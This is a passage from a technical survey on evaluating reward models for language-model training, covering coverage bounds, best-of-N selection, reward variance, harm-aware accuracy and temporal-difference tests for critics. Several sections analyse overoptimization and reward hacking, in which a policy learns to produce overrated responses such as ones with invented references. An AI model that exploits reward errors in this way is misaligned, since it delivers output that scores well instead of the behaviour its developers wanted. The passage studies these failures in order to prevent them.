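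Single-policy coverage requires only that the data cover one good policy, which the team hopes to match. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study this condition for methods that choose among a policy's samples. They prove that every such method loses at least a quarter of $\sqrt{C \times \text{mean squared error}}$ in some cases, where $C$ is now the average density ratio of the good policy. To reach this limit, a method must be pessimistic, meaning that it discounts high scores on responses that the initial policy rarely produces.

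Plain best-of-N is not pessimistic. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues' guarantee for it is

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N \times \text{mean squared error}}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. A larger N makes it more likely that the samples include a good response, but also that they include a bad one with a high score. In their experiments, they had a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, answer school mathematics problems and used N = 8,192. Selecting with the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent compared with not selecting at all, while a pessimistic method with the same reward model gave about the same accuracy as no selection. Three larger reward models raised accuracy by 4 to 13 percent with plain best-of-N. The initial policy's coverage of correct answers was the same in all four cases, so measuring it would not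 have helped a team avoid OASST.

It is unclear whether training with a KL penalty can succeed under single-policy coverage. Song and colleagues conjecture that it can't, because a limited KL divergence still allows very large density ratios.

The last kind of coverage depends on which errors the reward model can make. If its errors must follow a simple pattern, the held-out data only needs to cover that pattern, not every response. Suppose a reward model's only possible error is to overrate or underrate each extra word by a fixed amount. If response lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words in the held-out data and 100 words under the trained policy, the typical error on pairs only doubles, even if the policy never repeats a held-out response. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines this type of coverage for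 rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features. This coverage is never worse than the maximum density ratio and can be much better.

Class-based coverage is probably the main reason reward models work on new responses at all. But it depends on knowing the class, and a neural reward model's errors may not be linear in any features the team can name. The invented references are a problem because they have a feature that is almost absent from the held-out data.

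### Prompt shift, policy shift and fresh data

Prompts can shift as well as responses. Tang and colleagues show that $\sqrt{C}$ is at most a prompt factor times a response factor. Suppose 10 percent of the held-out prompts are about mathematics, but 40 percent of those in the run are. The prompt factor is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 4^2 + 0.9 \times 0.67^2}$, or about 1.4, so this fairly serious mismatch increases the error bound by only about 40 percent. A team can remove the mismatch by choosing different prompts. The response factor can be thousands of times larger, and the team can't remove it in advance because the run hasn't produced its responses yet.

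Tang and colleagues also give a bound for a team that evaluates several fixed policy checkpoints with one reward model and keeps the best. Adding checkpoints loosens this bound relatively little. At 95 percent confidence, having eight checkpoints instead of one increases the bound's sampling error by about 19 percent. More test prompts and responses reduce the sampling error but not the part of the bound that comes from poor coverage.

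Coverage can improve during training if the team keeps collecting labels. Kim and colleagues analyze a version of DPO in which each round samples new pairs from the current policy, labels them and updates the policy. They prove that if each batch is large enough, every update brings the policy closer to the target, which makes the next batch more informative. The number of labels needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ then grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while for any method restricted to pairs from the initial policy it grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two growth terms are 4.6 and 10,000, before constants.

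The proof assumes linear features and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so its figures are a poor guide to a real run, but its reasoning also applies to held-out data. Pairs from the initial policy cover the first steps of a run well and later steps less and less. If the team can do a short trial run, labeling some responses from the end of it would improve coverage where the original set is weakest. Wen and colleagues found that the source of the responses hardly mattered, but they compared only responses from untrained policies.

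### Low held-out error with high regret

The main negative result in this area is that a reward model can have low held-out error and still lead to a policy with high regret (Fluri et al., 2025, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*). This can happen when a bad kind of response, such as one with invented references, is rare in the held-out data, because the reward model can then score it very inaccurately with little effect on the held-out error.

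For a fixed held-out distribution, a low enough error rules out a large overrating of a rare type of response. If the type has probability $p$, overrating it by $a$ adds $pa^2$ to the mean squared error. With $p$ = 1 in 10,000, a root-mean-square error below 0.005 means that the reward model can't overrate the type by more than 0.5. But no single threshold works for every distribution, because whatever error the team achieves, a bad response could be rare enough for the reward model to overrate it greatly without exceeding that error.

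Regularization, such as a KL penalty, makes it harder for a rare response to dominate the policy's output, and how much harder depends on the penalty. The table shows how far a response's score must exceed all the others for it to make up half of the ideal policy's output, under a KL penalty and under a chi-squared penalty, with $\beta = 0.1$. The response is actually no better than the others, so its whole lead is error. The chi-squared divergence is $C - 1$, so it averages the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm. The chi-squared penalty follows Huang and colleagues' version, which halves the divergence.

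| Initial probability | Lead needed, KL penalty | Held-out error | Lead needed, chi-squared penalty | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.46 | 0.046 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.009 | 500 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.84 | 0.0002 | 5 million | 500 |

The same $\beta$ doesn't mean the same strength for both penalties, so the trend down each column matters more than any single entry. Under the KL penalty, the required lead grows slowly as the response gets rarer, and the lead's effect on the held-out error shrinks toward zero, so a low held-out error doesn't rule out such a flaw. Under the chi-squared penalty, the effect on the held-out error grows as the response gets rarer, so a reward model with a low held-out error can't contain such a flaw.

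Limiting the range of scores makes the KL penalty safer. If scores differ by at most 1 point and $\beta$ is 0.1, a type of response rarer than about 1 in 22,000 can't make up half of the output. The dangerous types are rare enough for the test to miss but common enough to make up half of the output despite the penalty. With 3,000 clean held-out responses, their probability is between about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 1,000. A larger $\beta$ or more held-out responses would narrow this probability range.

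Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observed the same kind of failure in five settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a toy gridworld and language model training. In each, the reward used for training correlated with the true reward on the behavior of a sensible initial policy, but training without a penalty lowered the true reward. In the language model experiment, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, training without a penalty lowered it from 16.4 to 9.2. It rose to 16.8 with the best-tuned KL penalty and to 16.9 with the best-tuned chi-squared penalty. The difference between the two penalties is within the variation across random seeds.

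Label noise can cause this failure even when the policy stays close to where it started. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) construct a problem with three possible responses in which more than half of the preference data involves the best one. A bad response appears only once and happens to win its comparison. They prove that DPO and several related methods then lose more than 0.15 in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least 10 percent, however large the dataset is. One of these methods uses a penalty based partly on chi-squared divergence. This doesn't contradict the table, because the preference data need not come from the initial policy, and a penalty for leaving that policy doesn't protect against responses that the policy already produces but the data barely covers.

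### How much the bounds say in practice

The bound is usually too loose to be useful for long responses. If training makes each token of a 500-token response 10 percent more probable, the whole response becomes $1.1^{500}$, or about $5 \times 10^{20}$, times more probable. In general, $C$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. The smallest KL divergence that Song and colleagues report for their summarization policies is 27 nats, with summaries of at most 53 tokens. $C$ is then at least $5 \times 10^{11}$, so even a root-mean-square error of 0.01 gives a bound of over 7,000 points on the average error.

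The theory is more informative for best-of-N, where $C$ is only about N/2. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that uses the correlation $\rho$ between score and true reward on the initial policy's responses:

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{gain in score} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(C-1)}\right)$$

with both gains in standard deviations. By the noise formula given earlier, an accuracy of 75 percent corresponds to a $\rho$ of 0.71. Best-of-16 raises a normally distributed score by 1.77 standard deviations, and the subtracted term is 1.91. The guaranteed gain is therefore about −0.2, so the bound can't rule out that selection makes the outputs slightly worse. If the errors were pure noise, the true gain would be 1.25. Guaranteeing any improvement at all would take a true accuracy of about 77 percent for best-of-16 and 95 percent for best-of-1,000.

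Reward models do far better in practice than these bounds suggest. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark closely tracked best-of-16 results, without any guarantee about coverage. The bounds describe the worst case, in which the reward model's largest errors fall on the outputs the policy produces. Ordinary reward models make some errors like that and many harmless ones. Candidate reward models trained on similar data may also share their worst errors, which lowers the quality of every resulting policy but doesn't change which one is best.

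Conversely, a bound based on error doesn't guarantee that candidates are ranked correctly. Suppose the true rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One candidate's score is exactly half the true reward, and another's is the true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their root-mean-square errors are 0.5 and 0.3, so the second has the lower bound, but only the first always picks the best of N responses. Upper bounds can mislead even when the scores are on the right scale, because a candidate with a bound of 0.3 may lose less reward than one with a bound of 0.1.

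For best-of-N, coverage $C$ depends only on N, so the bound can't use it to distinguish candidates. In policy-gradient training, each reward model produces its own policy with its own $C$, but the team can't measure $C$ before the run. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding what to include in the held-out set and how hard to optimize than for scoring the candidates.

### Measurable proxies for coverage

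The team can't measure coverage of a policy it hasn't trained yet, but it can look for warning signs in best-of-N outputs or a short trial run.

Likelihood is the easiest to check, because a language model gives the probability of any response. The team samples responses from the trial policy, computes each one's log density ratio against the initial policy, and averages the ratios to estimate the KL divergence. As the earlier example of 0.4 nats showed, this average can be low despite a severe failure, so the team should also read the responses with the largest ratios. These checks need unclipped values, but many training programs clip extreme log ratios for stability, as Tang and colleagues note.

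Effective sample size translates the density ratios into a number of useful held-out responses. If held-out response $i$ has density ratio $w_i$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{C}$$

For estimating error under best-of-16 sampling, 3,000 held-out responses from the initial policy are about as informative as 360 best-of-16 outputs. The loss is greater for pairs because the density ratios of the two responses multiply, so 1,500 random pairs are only about as informative as 22 pairs of best-of-16 outputs. This is why the previous section recommended deliberately including high-ranked responses.

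The formula's only support here is that it follows from the statistics of weighted averages. It describes how noisy a reweighted measurement would be, not how well the measurement would rank candidates. It can also fail badly. Suppose the 3,000 held-out responses include none with invented references. Under the ideal policy in that example, every ordinary response has the same density ratio, 0.31, so the effective sample size is the full 3,000. The average ratio reveals the problem, because it should be close to 1. A value of 0.31 means that 69 percent of the policy's output is of a kind missing from the held-out set, so the team should check the average ratio as well as the effective sample size.

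A team that already has eight reward models can measure their disagreement with little extra work. It puts each model's scores for a prompt on a common scale and looks for responses on which the scores differ widely. If disagreement is much higher on the trial policy's responses than on the held-out ones, the held-out accuracies probably don't apply to the trial policy's responses. Agreement is less informative, because models with the same base or the same preference data can share a blind spot. *Helping or Herding?*, an often-cited 2023 paper, reports that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

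In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a more direct measure of unfamiliarity. They trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from a 3-billion-parameter policy. The network makes larger errors on responses unlike its training data, so its error indicates how unfamiliar a response is. They subtracted this error from the reward model's score before choosing the best of N responses.

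On school mathematics problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at N = 512. With the correction, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.1 percent. The reward model's own features mattered. In a separate comparison, a version built on random features never exceeded 74.9 percent at N = 512. A network that reproduced the features more accurately was worse at the task, apparently because it also reproduced them well on unfamiliar responses.

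Part of the gain may have little to do with the reward model's reliability. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, selecting by the reward model alone reached 1.7 percent at N = 512, selecting by the corrected score reached 11.0 percent, and selecting by unfamiliarity alone reached 22.1 percent. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the unfamiliarity measure gave a better score to a response that followed the required answer format, which a program needs in order to mark it correct. Choosing the most typical response may just be a good way to get a properly formatted answer.

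Yu and colleagues used the measure to correct one reward model at a time and didn't test it for choosing among several. A team could try this by training one such network per candidate and dividing its error on the trial policy's responses by its average error on held-out responses. The division is needed because each candidate has its own features, so raw errors aren't comparable between candidates. If a candidate's ratio is far above the others', the trial policy's responses are unusually unfamiliar to it, and its held-out accuracy is less trustworthy.

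## Metrics that take the policy into account

Held-out accuracy gives a reward model the same score regardless of which policy it will be used to train. But in the experiment by Shang and colleagues described earlier, the reward model InternLM2-1.8B produced the best OLMo-2-1B policy and ruined two others. One of these was Llama-3.2-1B, and a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's less than 1 percent of the time. A metric has to use the policy as an input to predict both the success and the failures.

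### Reward variance and the speed of learning

The simplest such metric is reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to one prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-V)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where $V$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. Accuracy depends on the order of the scores, and variance on how far apart they are.

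Policy-gradient training moves the policy's weights in the direction

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-V)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

If every response the policy is likely to generate scores close to $V$, the first factor is close to zero for all of them. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the length of this gradient is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}}$ times a factor that depends only on the policy, so the objective is nearly flat when the variance is low.

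*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that after a flat start, the gradient cannot grow quickly enough to prevent slow training. The time needed to raise the average of any reward, including the gold reward, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer.

High accuracy doesn't prevent this. Suppose a policy writes ten different responses to a prompt, each 10 percent of the time:

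| | Reward model P | Reward model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, best response to worst | 0.10, 0.09, ... 0.01 | 1, then nine scores near 0 in reverse order |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 20% |
| Reward variance | 0.0008 | 0.09 |
| First push toward the best response | 0.0045 | 0.09 |

The push on a response is its probability times the gap between its score and the average score. This is the exact update when each response has its own adjustable weight. Q orders only 9 of the 45 pairs correctly, but its push toward the best response is 20 times as strong.

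The Princeton group proves a general version of this. For any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the gold reward arbitrarily slowly, and another that raises it quickly despite an accuracy of at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses. Accurate reward models can still work well in training, since at almost any level of accuracy some reward models raise the gold reward quickly and others slowly.

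A companion theorem shows that a reward model that trains one policy quickly may train another slowly. Suppose a reward model gives one good response a high score and every other response the same low score. A policy that sometimes writes the high-scoring response will learn quickly. If a policy almost never writes it, nearly all of its responses get equal scores, and it would learn faster from a reward model that favored a good response it writes more often.

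None of this applies to best-of-N, for which a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### Variance depends on scale

Much of P's disadvantage comes from the scale of its scores. Multiplying them by 10 would raise their variance 100-fold and increase P's push from a twentieth of Q's to half. Raw variances are therefore not comparable between reward models.

The Princeton group first puts the scores on a common scale. They sample ten responses to each of 500 prompts, subtract the mean of all 5,000 scores, and divide by their standard deviation. The total variance is then 1, so the reward variance is roughly the share of the total that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences in average score between prompts, which have no effect on training. For ArmoRM, the gold reward in most of the experiments, the same-prompt share is only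 0.26.

In preliminary experiments, multiplying all the reward scores by a constant didn't change the results, probably because it amplifies the noise in the gradient as well as the signal. With GRPO, the scale of the scores shouldn't matter anyway.

Variance can also come from wrong scores. Adding random noise to every score raises the variance and lowers the accuracy.

### How well variance predicted results

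The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, as the policy. The researchers trained five reward models that differed in the share of training prompts whose preference pairs came from the policy's own responses. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, and ArmoRM labeled all the pairs. They made a sixth, "flattened" reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores on half of the prompts by 0.001, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt. They then trained the policy with RLOO three times per reward model.

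| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback responses | Rank by early gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own pairs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% | 3 |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% | 2 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% | 4 |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% | 6 |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.11 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

The last column ranks the gains in gold reward a sixth of the way through training. Barring ties, only this order fits the published correlations. The flattened model has perfect accuracy but ranks no higher than fifth. Early in training, one imperfect reward model even did better than unaltered ArmoRM, which is the gold reward itself. In a long run, however, training with an imperfect model levels off sooner and may end in overoptimization.

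Reward variance had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.20 when measured on the policy's responses and −0.54 when measured on UltraFeedback's. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.83, but with six models even that is below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A bigger problem is that variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rank the five ordinary reward models in the same order, so only the artificial sixth model separates the two metrics. Without it, both have a correlation of 0.6, while accuracy on UltraFeedback responses has one of −0.3. The experiment therefore supports measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses at least as strongly as it supports measuring variance. The two metrics ranked the ordinary reward models differently in one repeat, which used a smaller Pythia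 model that had first been fine-tuned on UltraFeedback answers. In that repeat, the correlation across all six models was 0.09 for variance and 0.37 for accuracy on the policy's responses.

The group also trained six policies with four public reward models. This table gives the selection regret for three ways of choosing among the four, computed from the published gains:

| Policy | Best reward model | Variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback |
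|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 39 | 2 | 2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 44 | 22 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 14 | 0 or 13 (tie) | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 19 | 0 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 0 | 8 |

Three different reward models were each best for at least one policy, as the theory predicts, though some of the margins are within the variation between runs. Variance alone was a poor guide because it would have selected RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance and the lowest accuracy on the responses of all six policies. The score from the reward model used in training rose most with RM-Gemma-2B, but gold reward rose least with it for four of the six policies. Averaging variance with accuracy, as before, gives regrets of 2, 22,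 0, 11, 0 and 0, which is no real improvement on using only accuracy measured on the policy's responses.

So a team should use variance to reject candidates, not to choose the winner, because a very low value is a reason for concern but a high one may be noise.

### Which errors do harm

Shang and colleagues use the same update rule to sort a reward model's errors by their effect on training. Training lowers the probability of any response that scores below the policy's average. Scoring such a response slightly too low or far too low makes little difference to the final policy, so errors in that range are usually benign. The exception is when an excellent response scores below the average, because the policy then learns to avoid it.

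An error on a response that the policy almost never writes is also benign, at least for a while. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error hardly matters if the response's initial probability is below a threshold, but that threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. The earlier example, in which invented references grew from 1 in 10,000 responses to 69 percent of the output, is consistent with this result because the 69 percent describes a policy that has finished optimizing.

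The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one, which can lead to overoptimization. A smaller error can also do harm if it puts a common bad response above the average but below the best, because the policy may keep producing that response for a long time before shifting to better ones.

Some reward model errors help training. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1 percent of the time, a mediocre one 30 percent of the time and bad ones otherwise, with gold rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. The push toward a response is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. This is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent one. As the mediocre response becomes more common, the average rises toward 0.8, and the excellent response's advantage shrinks toward 0.2 while it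 is still rare. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would prevent this, because only the excellent response would then score above the average.

The proof behind this is weaker than it sounds. If the excellent response starts with probability $p$, training on the correct reward takes time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$, and training on the wrong one takes at most order $1/p$. The wrong reward is therefore guaranteed to be faster by a factor of order $p^{-1/13}$, which reaches 10 only when $p$ is 1 in 10 trillion (ignoring constants). The proof also treats responses as unrelated, but learning the mediocre response can help the model learn the excellent one if the two are similar.

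Still, Shang and colleagues saw something similar in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to meet two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb and beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When they gave half credit for each constraint, the policy could get stuck meeting only the easier one. When they gave credit only for meeting both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

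### Harm-aware accuracy

Harm-aware accuracy is ordinary accuracy with one kind of mistake forgiven. If the rejected response scores higher than the preferred one but still below the policy's average, the pair counts as correct:

$$\text{harm-aware accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i,y_{r,i}) < \max\{\,r(x_i,y_{c,i}),\ \bar V(x_i)\,\}\big]$$

Here $\bar V(x_i)$ is the average score of ten responses that the initial policy generates for the same prompt. If a prompt has several rejected responses, the metric uses the highest-scoring one.

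| Preferred response's score | Rejected response's score | Policy's average | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | correct | correct |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | wrong | correct |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | wrong | wrong |

Ordinary accuracy is 33 percent and harm-aware accuracy is 67 percent. In the second row, training will discourage both responses, so the reward model's misranking of them matters little. For a weaker policy that averages 0 on this prompt, the same mistake would count, and harm-aware accuracy would drop to 33 percent.

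A reward model's errors can raise its harm-aware accuracy. Suppose it overrates every response the policy writes by 5 points. This error cancels out of early training, so it makes the reward model no better, but it lifts $\bar V$ above the scores of most rejected responses and pushes harm-aware accuracy toward 100 percent. The metric could therefore favor a reward model that simply overrates the policy's style.

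Shang and colleagues tested the metric in their experiment with 13 reward models, which used RLOO. Their published scores give these Spearman correlations and regrets, with the earlier figures for ordinary accuracy alongside for comparison:

| Policy trained | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, harm-aware | Regret, ordinary | Regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26 | 0 |
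| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.11 | 0.39 | 18 | 0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16 | 22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3 | 3 |

The new metric was clearly better for the two Llama policies. But every correlation is below 0.4, and with 13 candidates none of these differences is reliable. Both zeros come from the same reward model, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. Harm-aware accuracy also selected this model for OLMo, where it finished eleventh.

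The two metrics rank the 13 reward models identically for Qwen3-1.7B. This policy is a base model with no instruction tuning, so its own responses probably score so low that hardly any rejected responses fall below their average. Harm-aware accuracy also did not identify InternLM2-1.8B as harmful, ranking it in the middle for both of the policies that this reward model severely degraded.

The correlation also improved in other settings. On a different set of prompts, it rose from −0.26 to −0.15 for Llama-3.2-1B. With the Skywork model as the gold model, it rose from 0.76 to 0.89, though the related candidates mentioned earlier inflate both figures.

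Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to pairs with improbable responses, since errors on those pairs should be harmless, but this didn't help consistently. Their weights use each response's average probability per token, which may reduce the weight of improbable responses too little. If one 200-token response averages 0.6 per token and another averages 0.5, the first is about $10^{16}$ times more probable, but its factor in the weight is only 1.2 times as large.

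### Reward models from another lineage

The largest policy-dependent effect so far is unrelated to variance. In the 17 PPO runs mentioned earlier, Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early stage of the Tulu 3 model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. DPO on similar preference data would have raised that average to 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
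|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu 3, training prompts match the run | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu 3, other training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu 3, poor scorers | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores but barely improved the policy. Choosing the benchmark's top model would have led to a regret of 94, or 14 if the choice had been limited to the nine matched models.

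Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the mismatch here lies in later training. Malik and colleagues used only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, so these runs don't show how a Qwen-based reward model, for example, would have performed.

The preference data can't explain the whole gap. With the same Tulu data, reward models built on Tulu 3 led to scores of 59.5 to 60.7, while the one built on Llama Instruct led to 56.4. The Llama-based models were good at judging the policy's initial responses, and gave the three best of the 17 results under best-of-16 with the same policy. The problem appeared only once the policy began to change, so a best-of-N trial would have missed it.

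One possible cause is that reward models favor text like their own base model's. On 977 prompts answered by eight language models, Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do. A Llama-based reward model may therefore train a Tulu policy to imitate Llama's style, which would not necessarily improve its test scores. Another possible cause is a mismatch of scale, because a fixed KL penalty has less effect when the reward model's scores are widely spread. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues reduced the penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325, but increasing it would have tested this explanation better. Late overoptimization is a less likely cause because they reported each run's best checkpoint, not its last.

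The effect doesn't seem universal. In Shang and colleagues' runs, the best reward model for Qwen3-1.7B was built on Llama, and the four built on Qwen3 came second, sixth, seventh and eighth. A different lineage is a good reason to test a candidate in a short trial run before committing to it, but not to reject it outright.

### When the measurements are worth their cost

Reward variance and the average in harm-aware accuracy need samples from the policy but no extra human labels. The held-out set proposed earlier already contains eight responses from the initial policy to each of 1,500 prompts. Scoring those 12,000 responses with eight candidates produces 96,000 scores and requires no new responses. By comparison, one of Shang and colleagues' training runs made two passes over 9,930 prompts with four responses to each, which meant generating about 79,000 responses and training the policy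 on them.

The measurement has to be repeated for each new policy, because it needs samples from that policy. This adds relatively little work for a team that trains one policy for weeks. But a team that publishes a reward model can't do the measurement for everyone who uses it, and a single leaderboard score will probably mislead some of those users.

For best-of-N, the team can skip both metrics and focus on accuracy. For a policy-gradient run, accuracy on the policy's own responses has the best record in these experiments, but it is the only measurement here that needs new labels. Variance is most useful when the candidates come from different sources. In the repeat where variance had almost no predictive value, the five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.69 and 0.76, so a team whose candidates are that close can ignore the differences.

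## Temporal-difference error on held-out responses

Accuracy and reward variance evaluate scores for finished responses. A critic predicts the final reward from an unfinished response, and preference datasets don't label unfinished responses, so choosing among critics requires a different metric. Temporal-difference (TD) error is the easiest to compute because it requires only stored responses, their final rewards and one pass of the critic over each response. It measures how much the critic's prediction changes from one token to the next, on the theory that a good critic changes its prediction only when a token makes a good result more or less likely.

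### TD error, Bellman error and value error

Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the first $t$ tokens, $\hat V(s_t)$ the critic's prediction and $r$ the reward for the finished response. With reward only at the end and no discounting (later rewards count in full), the TD error is

$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t) & \text{if the response continues} \\ r - \hat V(s_t) & \text{if the next token ends it} \end{cases}$$

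*The LLM Already Knows* (2025) uses the same formula, apart from a discount factor, and trains a value model with the sum of the squared errors as the loss.

The Bellman error is the average TD error over every token the policy might write next, and the value error is the critic's distance from the truth:

$$\epsilon(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\delta_t \mid s_t], \qquad \Delta(s_t) = \hat V(s_t) - V^{\pi}(s_t)$$

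In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the policy follows "It's" with "Canberra" 60 percent of the time and "Sydney" 40 percent, and the correct values after those words are 0.90 and 0. Suppose a critic predicts both of those values correctly but predicts 0.70 after "It's", where the correct value is 0.54. Its TD error is +0.20 if the response continues with "Canberra" and −0.70 if it continues with "Sydney". The Bellman error is 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.70, or −0.16, and the value error is 0.16.

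The team wants the value error to be low, but measuring it requires the true value. Computing the Bellman error requires the critic's prediction for every likely next token. A stored response gives only one of the two TD errors, +0.20 or −0.70.

### What a token-level score stands for

A TD test makes sense only for a score meant to predict the final reward. An ordinary reward model's intermediate outputs are mostly noise, so a large TD error on them is not evidence that the model judges finished responses poorly.

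Some preference-trained scores are closer to advantages. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that people judge behavior partly by how far it falls short of the best available choice. In one example, two walkers each take two steps and receive the same total reward, but one moves toward the goal and the other away from it. People would probably prefer the first. A score fitted to such preferences approximates the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other.

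Using an optimal advantage as a reward does surprisingly little harm in training, since the same policies remain optimal, but using it as a value prediction in a TD test makes no sense. For the answer "It's Canberra", the correct values are 0.54, 0.90 and 1, while the optimal advantages are all 0 because each token was the best one available. Those zeros would have no TD error until the last token, where the error would be 1.

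For complete responses to the same prompt, the two accounts of preference are equivalent, so this argument doesn't change the meaning of an ordinary reward model's final score. The argument matters when people compare fragments or single turns of a longer conversation.

DPO's token scores are also advantages, as Rafailov and colleagues show in *From r to Q\**:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

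Here $a_t$ is the next token, and $r(s_t,a_t)$ is zero until the end. Each score is therefore a change in value, and the running total of the scores matches $V^*$ up to a constant for each prompt.

But $V^*$ is not the plain average reward that a PPO critic predicts. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove that the running total equals

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{text so far}\big]$$

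where $r$ is the DPO model's own implied reward. This exponential average gives extra weight to the best outcomes. If the reward will be 0 or 1 with equal chance, the plain average is 0.5. The exponential average is 0.62 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.97 with $\beta = 0.05$, the setting Yuan and colleagues used.

A perfect DPO scorer therefore fails a TD test. With $\beta = 0.05$, the token that determines the reward raises the running total by 0.035 or lowers it by 0.965. The average change is -0.465, but it would be 0 for a correct value function. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average token score under the initial policy is always negative unless DPO has left the policy unchanged. Applying the KL penalty to each token doesn't fix the test, because the penalty cancels each DPO score exactly. Every DPO model, however bad, then gets a TD error of zero against its own final score.

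### Training a reward model to predict its own final score

The token-level scorer that Nikulkov built is a better subject for a TD test. To define the two terms that his method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), adds to the Bradley-Terry loss, write $r_k$ for the model's output after token $k$ and $r_K$ for its output at the last token:

$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(r_k - \mathrm{sg}[r_K]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1} - \mathrm{sg}[r_k]\big)^2$$

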